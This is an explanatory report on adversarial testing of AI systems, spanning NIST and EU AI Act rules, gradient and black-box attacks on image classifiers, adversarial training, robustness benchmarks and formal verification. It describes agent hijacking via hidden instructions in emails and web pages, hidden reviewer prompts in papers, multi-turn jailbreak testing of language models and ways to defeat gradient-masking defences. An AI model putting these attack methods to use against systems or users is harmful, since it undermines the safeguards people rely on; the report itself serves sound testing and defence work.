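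Comments on the preliminary draft of what is now NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* closed in January 2026. NIST held online working sessions in the spring, according to the profile's page, and planned to release a fuller public draft later that year.

### What NIST tests itself

NIST's AI centre evaluates models directly. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026).

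In January 2025, the centre published an experiment showing that testing only with existing attacks can greatly underestimate the danger. Its staff tested agents for hijacking, in which hidden instructions in an email or web page make an agent do something its user did not ask for. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time against an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Red-teamers then developed new attacks for that model, and the best one succeeded 81 percent of the time.

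The staff also repeated attacks, because a language model can answer differently each time. The average success rate rose from 57 percent on one attempt to 80 percent over 25 attempts. With an independent 57 percent chance on every attempt, almost every attack would have worked at least once in 25 tries. So the agent must have resisted some attacks far more consistently than others, which a single average would not show.

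The centre's recent guidance is about other risks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft opened for comment in November, covers how to measure "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from using a model. An uplift study could show that a chatbot makes a dangerous task easier for a novice, but it would not test for a trigger that an attacker has planted in the chatbot.

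The *Key Practices* document makes ten voluntary recommendations, mainly about highly capable agents during training and evaluation. It defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary instructed. Misbehavior that an attacker causes by triggering a Trojan may therefore fall outside the definition, although the advice on monitoring and preserving evidence would still help.

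In July 2026, NIST also launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models on exclusive data, according to Kelley (2026) in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. Keeping test data private makes it harder for developers to train on the answers, but a high score is not evidence that a model can resist attacks. The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to Bennet (2026) in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*.

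NIST's most direct work on planted behaviour has been its part in TrojAI, a US government research programme that tested Trojan detectors but did not approve any products.

### How advice becomes an obligation

A general federal duty to test AI products against attacks looks unlikely for now. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, on the day of the renaming order, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The pressure on companies to test comes from narrower sources.

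**Federal buyers.** A 2014 law requires federal agencies to secure their information systems, and agencies use SP 800-53 to choose the controls. If an agency adopts a finished AI overlay, it could therefore apply to contractors whose systems the agency uses. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office also requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI systems before using them. An agency that cannot see the model may test it by sending queries and observing the answers, but this method is poorly suited to finding a Trojan's secret trigger. The memorandum does not prescribe testing with adversarial examples or searching for Trojans.

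Defence contracts may become stricter. The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires, covering risks such as data poisoning and adversarial tampering. Suppliers would have to run attack tests if the framework, or a contract based on it, specified them.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans certain intentional uses of AI, such as unlawful discrimination. It protects a company that discovers its own violation through adversarial testing or red-teaming. It can also protect a company that finds a violation through an internal review, if the company substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. NIST's revisions to the profile can therefore change what a company must do to qualify after an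 internal review, without a vote by the Texas legislature.

This gives companies an incentive to test but does not require them to. The law also does little about the attacks discussed here. A company that carelessly lets a Trojan into its CV tool has not intentionally discriminated against anyone, so it may have committed no violation and need no defense.

Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, had a similar design. It aimed to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. Companies had a defence if they found a violation, for example through adversarial testing, fixed it, and otherwise followed NIST's framework or an accepted equivalent. The act did not require an attack test either. The governor asked for changes when he signed it, and lawmakers later postponed its start from February to June 2026. A company should check the current text before counting on that defence.

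**Sector regulators.** The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more power than NIST over medical devices because it can keep them off the market. Since 2023, US law has required makers of internet-capable devices to show how they will address cybersecurity vulnerabilities. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance recommends security testing, including penetration tests, and its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists data poisoning and model evasion among the threats. These are recommendations, but a maker of software that reads X-rays would need a good reason to submit no evidence on either threat. Of these bodies, the FDA is the most likely to ask for an attack test, though it has not set a general attack method or attack budget.

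A buyer can make any NIST document binding by writing it into a contract. But a clause requiring a supplier to "follow the AI Risk Management Framework" would let the supplier choose the test, unless the contract also named an attack and a minimum score.

Voluntary guidance can also matter after something has gone wrong. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs could come to use the Cyber AI Profile as a de facto benchmark. A plaintiff might argue that a careful company would have followed it. But because the profile specifies outcomes rather than methods, the company could answer that it had pursued the same outcome another way, and a court would have to decide whether its method was good enough.

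**Audits.** ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and companies can hire an outside body to certify them against it. The auditor checks, among other things, that the company has defined and documented how it verifies and validates its systems. The standard does not prescribe an attack test, but if the company's risk assessment lists adversarial examples, the auditor can ask what it did about them. The certificate covers the management system, not the robustness of any one model.

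### Comparison with the EU

The EU and NIST regimes differ most in legal force. Their approaches to testing are more alike, since neither yet specifies an attack and a pass mark that every provider must use.

| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | NIST guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding, from December 2027 for Annex III systems | Voluntary, unless a law, regulator or contract adopts it |
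| Attacks named | Five items, including data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples | 23 numbered classes, including backdoor poisoning |
| Tests specified | A duty to test, with the attacks and thresholds left open until standards settle them | Advice to evaluate security, and software for doing so |
| Assessor | The provider or a notified body, depending on the system | Whoever the organisation, its customer or its regulator chooses |

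NIST's advice is more demanding than the EU's internal-control procedure about who assesses a system. Measure 1.3 of the framework recommends involving independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. The EU procedure, in Annex VI, does not require this separation, so the engineer who built a CV tool may also attack it in testing. A European provider could follow NIST's recommendation at little cost.

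### Using NIST-based evidence in Europe

A provider can put results from a NIST-based test into its EU technical file. Annex IV does not limit the file to European methods, and a Dioptra record contains much of what the file needs, such as the settings, scores and test logs. But following NIST's documents gives no presumption of conformity, because they are not harmonised standards. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give one either.

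The provider also has to check that the old test applies to the system's use in Europe. Suppose an American company tested its CV tool with 1,000 English-language CVs containing hidden text, and 38 of the attacks succeeded. It now wants to sell the tool in Germany. The result is useful evidence about the English version, but the tool may process German text differently, and German applicants may use other file formats. The company would need to test the version it intends to sell on at least a new sample of German CVs.

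The American test may also fall short of Article 9(8), which requires thresholds to be set before testing. If the team decided only after its attack that 3.8 percent was acceptable, the company should set a threshold for the European product and then test again.

The table of attack terms above can help translate the report, but the translation takes judgment. For example, NIST gives indirect prompt injection its own number (015), separate from evasion, but the AI Act's list has no separate entry for it. Hidden instructions in a CV still fit the Act's broad definition of adversarial examples, so the provider should file the result under Article 15(5) and explain why.

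An American laboratory may run the tests, and a notified body may consider its report, but following NIST's guidance does not by itself qualify the laboratory to act as a notified body. Article 39 of the AI Act allows assessment bodies from outside the EU to do so only where the EU has an agreement with their country. Without an agreement covering AI, the maker of a surgical robot would still need a European body to review the American results and decide whether to ask for more.

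## How is a system tested with adversarial examples?

A tester takes inputs that the system handles correctly, alters each one within a set limit to try to make the system fail, and counts how many it still gets right. That count can overstate the system's resistance but not understate it, because a stronger attack might have fooled the system more often. Testers therefore put much of their effort into making the attack strong.

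### The tester's problem

For an image classifier, the tester looks for a change δ (delta) to an image x that makes the model's loss as large as possible:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), where no value in δ exceeds ε in either direction

Here f is the model, y is the correct label, and L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the output is. L is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. If that probability is 95 percent, the loss is about 0.05, and if it is 1 percent, the loss is about 4.6. Every value in the altered image must also stay between 0 and 1 for the image to be valid.

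There are too many possible changes to an input to try them all. Even if each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image could only go up, go down or stay the same, the number of combinations would have more than 1,400 digits. A tester who has the model's weights therefore uses the gradient, which shows whether slightly raising each value would increase or decrease the loss.

### Following the gradient

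Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the simplest gradient attack, the fast gradient sign method. It takes a single step:

δ = ε × sign(gradient of the loss)

The attack changes every pixel value by the full budget, in whichever direction raises the loss. For the linear stop-sign model, no attack within the budget can do better. For a deep network, the step is partly a guess, because the gradient describes the model's behaviour only close to the original image. Even so, one network misclassified 87 percent of the altered images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, at a budget of 0.1 on rescaled pixel values.

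Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the idea in smaller steps:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Move any value that has gone beyond the budget back to its limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

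Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100 on a scale of 0 to 255, the budget allows a change of up to 8, and each step is 2. After four steps in the same direction, the pixel reaches 108. A fifth would take it to 110, so PGD resets it to 108. By then thousands of other pixels have changed too, and the gradient may point towards making this one darker. PGD can then darken it, whereas the one-step attack would have left it at 108.

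In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) ran projected gradient descent (PGD) for 50 steps of 1/255, allowing each pixel value to change by at most 8/255. A value could reach that limit in eight steps, leaving 42 steps for corrections.

The tester also has to decide what counts as success. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a specific wrong label, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign.

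### Attacking without the weights

A tester who can only send images and read the scores can estimate the gradient one value at a time, but this takes thousands of queries per step. The Square Attack doesn't use gradients. It changes a random square of pixels, keeps the change if the scores move towards a mistake, and tries again.

Attacks that don't use the model's weights usually find fewer failures than attacks that do. Amini and colleagues tested a small CIFAR-10 network that classified 84.6 percent of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 57.4 percent under the Square Attack and to 49.1 percent under a gradient attack with the same budget. A tester without the weights would have overestimated this model's resistance by about eight percentage points.

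A transferred attack needs even less access. The tester builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and tries them on the real one. *RobustBlack* (2024) describes such attacks on well-defended image models. Against the strongest defence, the best attack succeeded only 12.5 percent of the time, even though the attackers used a defended substitute to improve their chances. In tests by Amini and colleagues, attacks that included gradient methods fooled what appears to be the same model on about a quarter of the images it had classified correctly.

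The choice of substitute also affects the result. *RobustBlack* found that the gradients of defended models resemble those of other defended models more than those of ordinary ones. Examples built on a defended substitute worked better against defended targets but worse against ordinary ones. A tester who does not know how the target was trained should therefore try both kinds of substitute, since a transferred attack may fail only because the substitute was the wrong kind.

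### Stickers and other physical attacks

To simulate a sticker, the tester instead limits which pixels can change. Pixels inside a small patch can take any value, and the rest of the image stays the same. A patch of 5 × 5 pixels covers 2.4 percent of a 32 × 32 image.

An attacker who sticks a printed patch on a road sign cannot control the exact pixels that reach the model, because the camera's distance, angle and lighting vary and a printer cannot reproduce every colour. The tester therefore optimises the patch to raise the model's average loss across many versions of the scene, then prints it, sticks it on a real object and takes photographs. The report should state the distances, angles and lighting, because a patch that works at two metres may have no effect at twenty.

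### Counting what survives

To calculate robust accuracy, the tester counts the inputs that survive every attack. Suppose a tester has 1,000 images:

| Stage | Images still correct |
|---|---|
| Before any attack | 940 |
| After the first attack | 520 |
| After both attacks | 430 |

Ordinary accuracy is 94 percent and robust accuracy is 43 percent. An image counts toward robust accuracy only if the system classifies it correctly under both attacks, since a real attacker needs only one that works. If the second attack on its own had left 600 images correct, averaging the accuracies under the two attacks would have given 56 percent, which is 13 points too high.

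The same test also gives an attack success rate, which depends on which images are counted. The attacks caused errors on 510 of the 940 images the model had classified correctly, a success rate of 54 percent. Subtracting the 43 percent accuracy under attack from 100 would give 57 percent, but that figure also counts the 60 images the model got wrong without any attack.

If the thousand images are a random sample, the score also has a 95 percent margin of error of about three percentage points either way. This margin covers only the chance involved in picking images, not how much lower the score would be under a better attack.

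Some published robustness figures are based on a single attack. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), the researchers who popularised the term "robust accuracy" used it to mean accuracy under PGD with a fixed step. In the example, a report based only on the first attack would have given a figure of 52 percent.

### How weak tests flatter a model

The simplest mistake is to use too few steps. If each PGD step is 1/255 and the attack starts from the original image, five steps cannot move any value more than 5/255, even if the reported budget is 8/255. The small network in Amini and colleagues' tests scored 64.3 percent at 5/255 and 49.1 percent at 8/255, so this mistake could add about 15 points to a score.

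Some testers also save time by attacking fewer images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes a test that used a quarter of the usual images and gave scores about 0.5 percent above the published ones.

A defence can also hide the gradient. Suppose a company rounds each brightness value to one of 16 levels before the image reaches the classifier. A tiny change usually rounds back to the same level, so the loss does not change and the gradient is zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the model looks robust. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the gradient as if there were no rounding, use it to make an adversarial image, and then use that image against the complete system.

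In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

After that, researchers increasingly tested their defences with adaptive attacks, which are attacks designed to break a particular defence. But in 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried to test them this way. Designing a good adaptive attack takes skill, and the people who built a defence may not be the best people to do it.

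Defences that use randomness are also difficult to test. Some systems use an image generator to "purify" each input, with a slightly different result every time. Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART*, a paper on automated testing, that such defences looked strong until Kassis and colleagues calculated the gradients correctly and sampled the randomness often enough. If a tester attacks each image only once, the result may be due to chance.

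A few checks can expose a weak test. According to *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), accuracy should fall as the perturbation budget or the number of steps increases, and attacks that use the model's weights should normally do more damage than attacks that don't. If the Square Attack lowers accuracy more than PGD does, the tester should suspect hidden gradients. A test that passes these checks may still have missed a better attack.

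*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues. The checklist recommends adapting the attack to the defence, using several kinds of attack, and checking that each has converged, meaning that running it longer would make little difference. An assessor could ask for evidence of all three without knowing how to build an attack.

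### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein released AutoAttack in 2020 to make good testing less dependent on the tester's skill. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and seeks any wrong label;
- a second version that aims at particular wrong labels and uses a different loss;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label;
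- the Square Attack, which can still work when a defence hides its gradients.

Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models. According to Talluri, robust accuracy was lower than previously reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 points. Undefended models do far worse. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, found that nearly all its undefended models fell below 10 percent accuracy under AutoAttack.

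RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended image models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists the best score in each of its four main categories:

| Images | Largest change allowed | Best robust accuracy | Same model without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 for each value | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Total change (ℓ₂) of 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% |
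| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 for each value | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 for each value | 62.12% | 78.80% |

The second row instead uses the ℓ₂ size of a change, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. A limit of 0.5 allows a change of 0.5 to a single value, or of about 2.3/255 to all 3,072 values at once. The limits in the other rows are called ℓ∞ ("L-infinity") budgets.

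Even under the 8/255 limit, the best CIFAR-10 model misclassifies about one image in four. Its score can't be used to judge whether it is more robust than the ImageNet model, because ImageNet is a harder task but was tested with a limit half as large.

When Bunzel's paper came out in July 2026, the newest model on the leaderboard was from 2024. Stronger models may exist that nobody has submitted.

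All four records come from Amini and colleagues. They take a model that someone else has already made robust and, at many points inside it, replace values close to a typical value with the typical value itself. On CIFAR-10 this raised the record from 73.71 to 75.28 percent. But it also hides part of the gradient, as the paper acknowledges, so some of the gain could come from making adversarial examples harder to find rather than from added robustness.

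They checked for this in two ways. First, they ran the Square Attack, which needs no gradient, and it also did less damage after the change. Second, they designed an adaptive attack using knowledge of where the blocking took place. On a small network, it reduced the modified model's robust accuracy from 55.50 to 55.26 percent, still well above the original model's 51.56 percent. This is encouraging, but they did not run the adaptive attack on the much larger record-holding models. An attack that calculates gradients as if the blocking were absent, as in the rounding example, would be a stricter test.

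RobustBench accepts adaptive attacks from outsiders and aims to show the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. Its maintainers argue that standard attacks are accurate enough for most models if the leaderboard restricts which kinds of defence can enter. A company's product has no such restriction, so its AutoAttack score may be misleading if it puts a filter in front of the model or randomises the input.

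AI agents could make adaptive attacks easier to carry out. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures whether language models can break published image defences without help. Talluri reports that the best early agent succeeded on 75 percent of simplified exercises but only 13 percent of defences in their original research code. AI systems have become much better at programming since those results from early 2025, so they may soon break defences that survived only because nobody had time to attack them.

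### Training on adversarial examples

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training. At each stage of training, the developer attacks the current version of the model with altered images, then trains it on those images with their correct labels.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit classifier on adversarial examples from their one-step attack, which cut its error rate on such examples from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving error rates of 86 to 90 percent. When the attack fooled the adversarially trained model, the model's average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4 percent. As with the Trojaned sign classifier, a safeguard triggered by low confidence would miss many of these errors.

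Later developers mostly switched to PGD because a model trained against one-step attacks may fail against repeated ones. It is expensive, since ten attack steps need about ten extra passes through the network for every training update. Amini and colleagues' results for two small CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, one with ordinary training and one trained against PGD at 8/255, show what it buys:

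| Budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.4% | 84.6% |
| 1/255 | 49.1% | 81.1% |
| 2/255 | 4.9% | 77.7% |
| 4/255 | 0.0% | 68.9% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 49.1% |

The trained defence makes the model much more accurate under attack but lowers its accuracy on ordinary images by almost ten points. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones to see how common this loss is. Where the accuracy of an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture was known, the average loss ranged from 4 to 14 points, depending on the category. On the easy digit task, however, adversarial training slightly improved accuracy on ordinary images. Researchers disagree about how much of the loss is unavoidable, and newer models tend to lose less.

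Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Let q be the share of inputs that an attacker has altered at 8/255. The two networks in the table make the same number of errors when

(1 − q) × 9.8 = q × 49.1

which gives a q of about 17 percent. If fewer than one input in six is an attack, the ordinary network makes fewer mistakes overall. But mistakes don't all cost the same. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, adversarial training pays off once about one input in 500 is an attack. A provider weighing accuracy against cybersecurity under Article 15 of the AI Act could put a calculation like this in its technical file.

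The developer also has to choose when to stop training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes "robust overfitting", in which robust accuracy on new images peaks partway through training and then falls sharply. A company that tested the model at its peak and then kept training might sell a less robust version than the one it tested.

### Automating the tests

Auto-ART, free software that Talluri released in 2026, combines more than 50 attacks with checks on the test itself. It checks for hidden gradients and calculates a quick robustness score before starting the slower attacks. It then measures robustness under several kinds of limit, reports the worst result as well as the average, and links the evidence to legal and technical frameworks.

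The quick score measures how well the model separates classes internally. Talluri tried it on ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, and its ranking largely matched AutoAttack's. The reported agreement corresponds to about 41 of the 45 pairs of models being in the same order. The ranking is useful for deciding which models to examine first, but it does not show how often attacks succeed. The claimed thirtyfold speedup is hard to check because the paper gives AutoAttack's running time as about 360 seconds per model in one place and 5,420 seconds for the largest model in another.

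The check for hidden gradients caught 11 of 12 known cases. That rate may overstate the check's accuracy because Talluri chose the threshold using those same cases, and with only 12 cases the true rate could be as low as 64 percent. The formula also raises an alarm when the average gradient is large, but a defence such as rounding makes the gradient zero, so the check could miss it. Auto-ART reduces this risk by comparing attacks that use the model's weights with attacks that don't, and by adding a noise test.

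Talluri's most useful experiment varied the kind of limit placed on an attack's changes. The ten models had been trained mainly against small changes to every value. When Auto-ART also allowed changes concentrated in fewer values, robust accuracy fell by 12.3 points on average across the limits and by 23.5 points under the worst one. The size of the drop depends on how much change each limit allows, and some allowed much more than RobustBench does, including a total change of 2.0 where RobustBench allows 0.5. The sample also left out the leaderboard's record holders. The result is still good evidence that a score for one kind of change should not stand in for the others.

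For Article 15, Auto-ART lists worst-case accuracy and the hidden-gradient check as evidence on adversarial examples, and poisoning success rates as evidence on data poisoning. It lists attack success rates under the Measure function of NIST's risk framework. This mapping could save a provider some paperwork, but neither the EU nor NIST has set the pass marks. The sample configuration requires a robust accuracy of at least 40 percent, so the model in the worked example above would pass with its 43 percent, even though attacks made it misclassify more than half the images it had originally classified correctly. The paper gives August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties, which the EU has since postponed.

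### Testing language models

Language models need a different kind of test because text has no natural equivalent of a limit on how much each pixel can change. Changing a pixel's brightness by 1/255 is hard to see, but adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. An attacker can also rewrite a whole request, hide instructions in a document or spread an attack over several messages.

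Testers limit the attacker's effort, for example by the number of attempts, the length of the conversation or the time available. They must also decide what counts as a failure. A misread stop sign is clearly a failure, but an answer about preventing fraud is harder to judge because it might also help someone commit fraud. Testers also need to try each prompt more than once, because the system's answers vary.

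*AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) presents free software for this kind of testing. The software prepares test cases, sends them to the model, uses a second language model to judge the answers, and writes a report with logs and suggested fixes. Testers can add their own cases and repeat a run as often as their resources allow.

The researchers, from the University of Oulu, tested nine openly available language models with 25 conversations in which a user gradually sought harmful information while concealing the purpose. They did this once with fixed messages and once with a small helper model that could rewrite each message in response to the target's last answer. Human reviewers then checked the automatic judge's decisions:

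| | Fixed messages | Adapted messages |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 225 | 225 |
| Harmful answers, according to people | 19 | 108 |
| Harmful answers, according to the judge | 60 | 113 |
| False alarms by the judge | 44 | 12 |
| Harmful answers the judge missed | 3 | 7 |

The attack succeeded in 8 percent of conversations with fixed messages and 48 percent with adapted ones. A provider who used only a published list of prompts could have concluded that these models were fairly safe. The helper model had only 3 billion parameters, so an attacker would not need much computing power to adapt messages this way. NIST found a similar gap in its hijacking experiment when red-teamers developed new attacks for a specific agent.

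The judge was much less reliable in the fixed-message test, where nearly three-quarters of its alarms were false. Its mistakes also reversed the ranking of the two most resistant models under adapted messages. It counted two failures for Qwen 3.5 and three for Nemotron 3 Super, but human review found three for Qwen and two for Nemotron. With only 25 conversations per model, this difference means little. For a model with two failures, the 95 percent interval for the true failure rate runs from 2 to 25 percent.

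AVISE does not map its results to the AI Act or NIST's framework, so a provider would have to do that separately. The experiment also covers only one family of attacks. Its results would be useful evidence in the red-teaming of a general-purpose model, but testing a tool that ranks CVs would require replacing the harmful requests with attempts to change an applicant's score.

### Do small changes resemble real attacks?

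Critics of tests based on a perturbation budget point out that few real attackers have reason to stay within 8/255. A fraudster trying to fool a camera can use a mask, a sticker or a different image. Two known incidents fit this criticism, since neither depended on tiny changes to pixel values. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes how two people in China used manipulated video to get past face recognition in a tax system and collected about $77 million through fake invoices. In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported finding hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 research papers, much like the hidden text in the CV example.

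Experiments also support the criticism. Talluri describes a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the worst attack for each model, accuracy fell below random guessing, even for models with good average scores. Models that resisted one kind of change did not reliably resist others.

The best argument for small-perturbation tests is that anyone can repeat them. Two laboratories using the same model, images, budget and version of AutoAttack should get nearly the same score, but they may not if they design their own stickers. RobustBench also cites research in which training against small changes made models more resistant to some changes they had not seen.

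These tests also set a minimum standard. An attacker who may change each value by up to 16/255 can make every change available to one limited to 8/255, so a model's true robust accuracy cannot rise as the limit grows, and a model that fails at 8/255 will also fail at 16/255. But passing at 8/255 is no evidence that the model can withstand adversarial stickers. It also doesn't show that every attack within the limit would fail, which would take a mathematical guarantee.

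How much a failure matters depends on how images reach the model. If a bank lets customers upload identity photos, an attacker can control every pixel in the file, so a model that fails at 2/255 has a serious weakness. If the bank takes the photos itself in a branch, an attacker would find it much harder to make such precise changes, and a test with printed masks and patches would be more informative.

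## Can robustness be proved instead of tested?

For some models, researchers can prove that no change to a particular input, up to a stated size, will alter the model's answer. Formal verification does this by calculating limits on what a network can output. Randomised smoothing does it by taking the model's most common answer across many noisy copies of the input. Both methods mostly cover small changes, and neither yet works for large language models.

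### What a failed attack leaves open

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a failed attack shows only that this particular attack found nothing.

SoundnessBench, a set of test problems, shows how misleading a failed attack can be. Its designers built networks with adversarial examples that standard attacks would struggle to find. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool found such examples in 45 of the 60 problems, while a simple tool that attacked the same networks with PGD found none. Failed attacks should be less misleading on ordinary networks, where adversarial examples aren't deliberately hidden.

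A robustness guarantee covers every change within the budget, so a better attack cannot overturn it. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and for which such a guarantee holds. A model's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack.

### Bounding a network's outputs

Formal verification, the subject of ISO/IEC 24029-2, considers all the inputs an attacker could produce at once. Take a toy sign classifier that reads two brightness values, x₁ and x₂, and has two neurons:

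neuron A = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

neuron B = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

score = 0.3 − A − B

A score above zero means "stop sign". In the original image both values are 0.5, so both neurons output 0 and the score is 0.3. The attacker may change each value by up to 0.1, so each can be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6.

The simplest form of bound propagation carries these ranges through the network one layer at a time:

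1. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and so does x₂ − x₁.
2. Each neuron replaces negative values with 0, so its output lies between 0 and 0.2.
3. The score is therefore at least 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1.

Since −0.1 is below zero, this calculation cannot rule out a mistake, even though no attack within the budget can succeed. Neuron A is active only when x₁ is larger and neuron B only when x₂ is larger, so they can never both output 0.2. The calculation treats the neurons as independent, which makes the bound too loose. In a deep network, this kind of error grows from layer to layer.

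Branch-and-bound tightens the result by splitting the problem into cases. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, neuron B outputs 0, and if x₂ is larger, neuron A outputs 0. The score is at least 0.1 in both cases, and together they cover every possible input, so the proof is complete. If either case had still allowed a negative score, the tool would have kept splitting it until it found a proof or a real adversarial example.

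Proving robustness is difficult because a network with 300 neurons, each of which could be on or off, has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a 91-digit number. Tools avoid checking most of these individually because many neurons cannot switch when the input changes only within a small budget, and because one good bound can settle a large group of cases together.

Better bounds also reduce the need to split. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the competition in 2025 and 2026, bounds each neuron's output with linear functions of the inputs. In the toy network, let d = x₁ − x₂. Neuron A never exceeds 0.1 + 0.5d, and neuron B never exceeds 0.1 − 0.5d. When the two bounds are added, d cancels out, so the total is at most 0.2 and the score is at least 0.1, without any splitting. In larger networks these bounds are looser, so α,β-CROWN combines them with branch-and-bound.

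### What the verifiers can handle

Each problem in VNN-COMP consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems, and α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94 percent. A tool solves a problem by proving the property or by finding an input that violates it, called a counterexample. The winner's total consisted of 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, so it proved only 59 percent of the properties. These are some of its results:

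| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
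| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The tiny sentence classifiers supplied almost a third of the problems. Without them, the winner's share falls to 91 percent. The participants also voted on which problems belonged in the main track, so the 94 percent figure doesn't estimate the chance that a tool could verify a provider's product.

Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its properties let the attacker change only one pixel, while others cover all 150,528 input values (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The vision transformers are small but contain operations that are harder to bound. The designers had also removed images that PGD could break or that a simple verifier could easily prove robust.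 No tool in the competition proved any property of the traffic-sign networks.

Progress has been uneven. On CIFAR-100, the winner solved 64.5 percent of the problems in 2025 and 80 percent in 2026, though the problems may not have been identical. On the vision transformers, its share fell slightly, from 62.5 to 61.5 percent.

### Errors in the proofs

Verifiers can have bugs. Talluri reports that SoundnessBench exposed errors in three established tools. In the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, even though its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding agent.

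Some false proofs may go unnoticed. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than the winner, and received full marks because nobody produced a counterexample. But Kaulen and colleagues warn that this benchmark is poor at exposing false proofs because its designers removed most images with known adversarial examples. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

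Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a proof with a very small margin might fail on the hardware in the finished product. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another. An assessor should ask which verifier and hardware the provider used, and whether a second verifier agrees. The competition's organisers want tools to eventually output proofs that other software can check.

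### What certified accuracy costs

For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained image classifiers with a method designed to make them easier to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe the models as state of the art. For each category, the table shows the model with the higher certified accuracy. "Unresolved" is the share of test images for which α,β-CROWN did not reach an answer within 1,000 seconds.

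| Images and budget per value | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At 8/255, the certified model does worse without any attack than the best model on the RobustBench leaderboard does under attack (75.28 percent).

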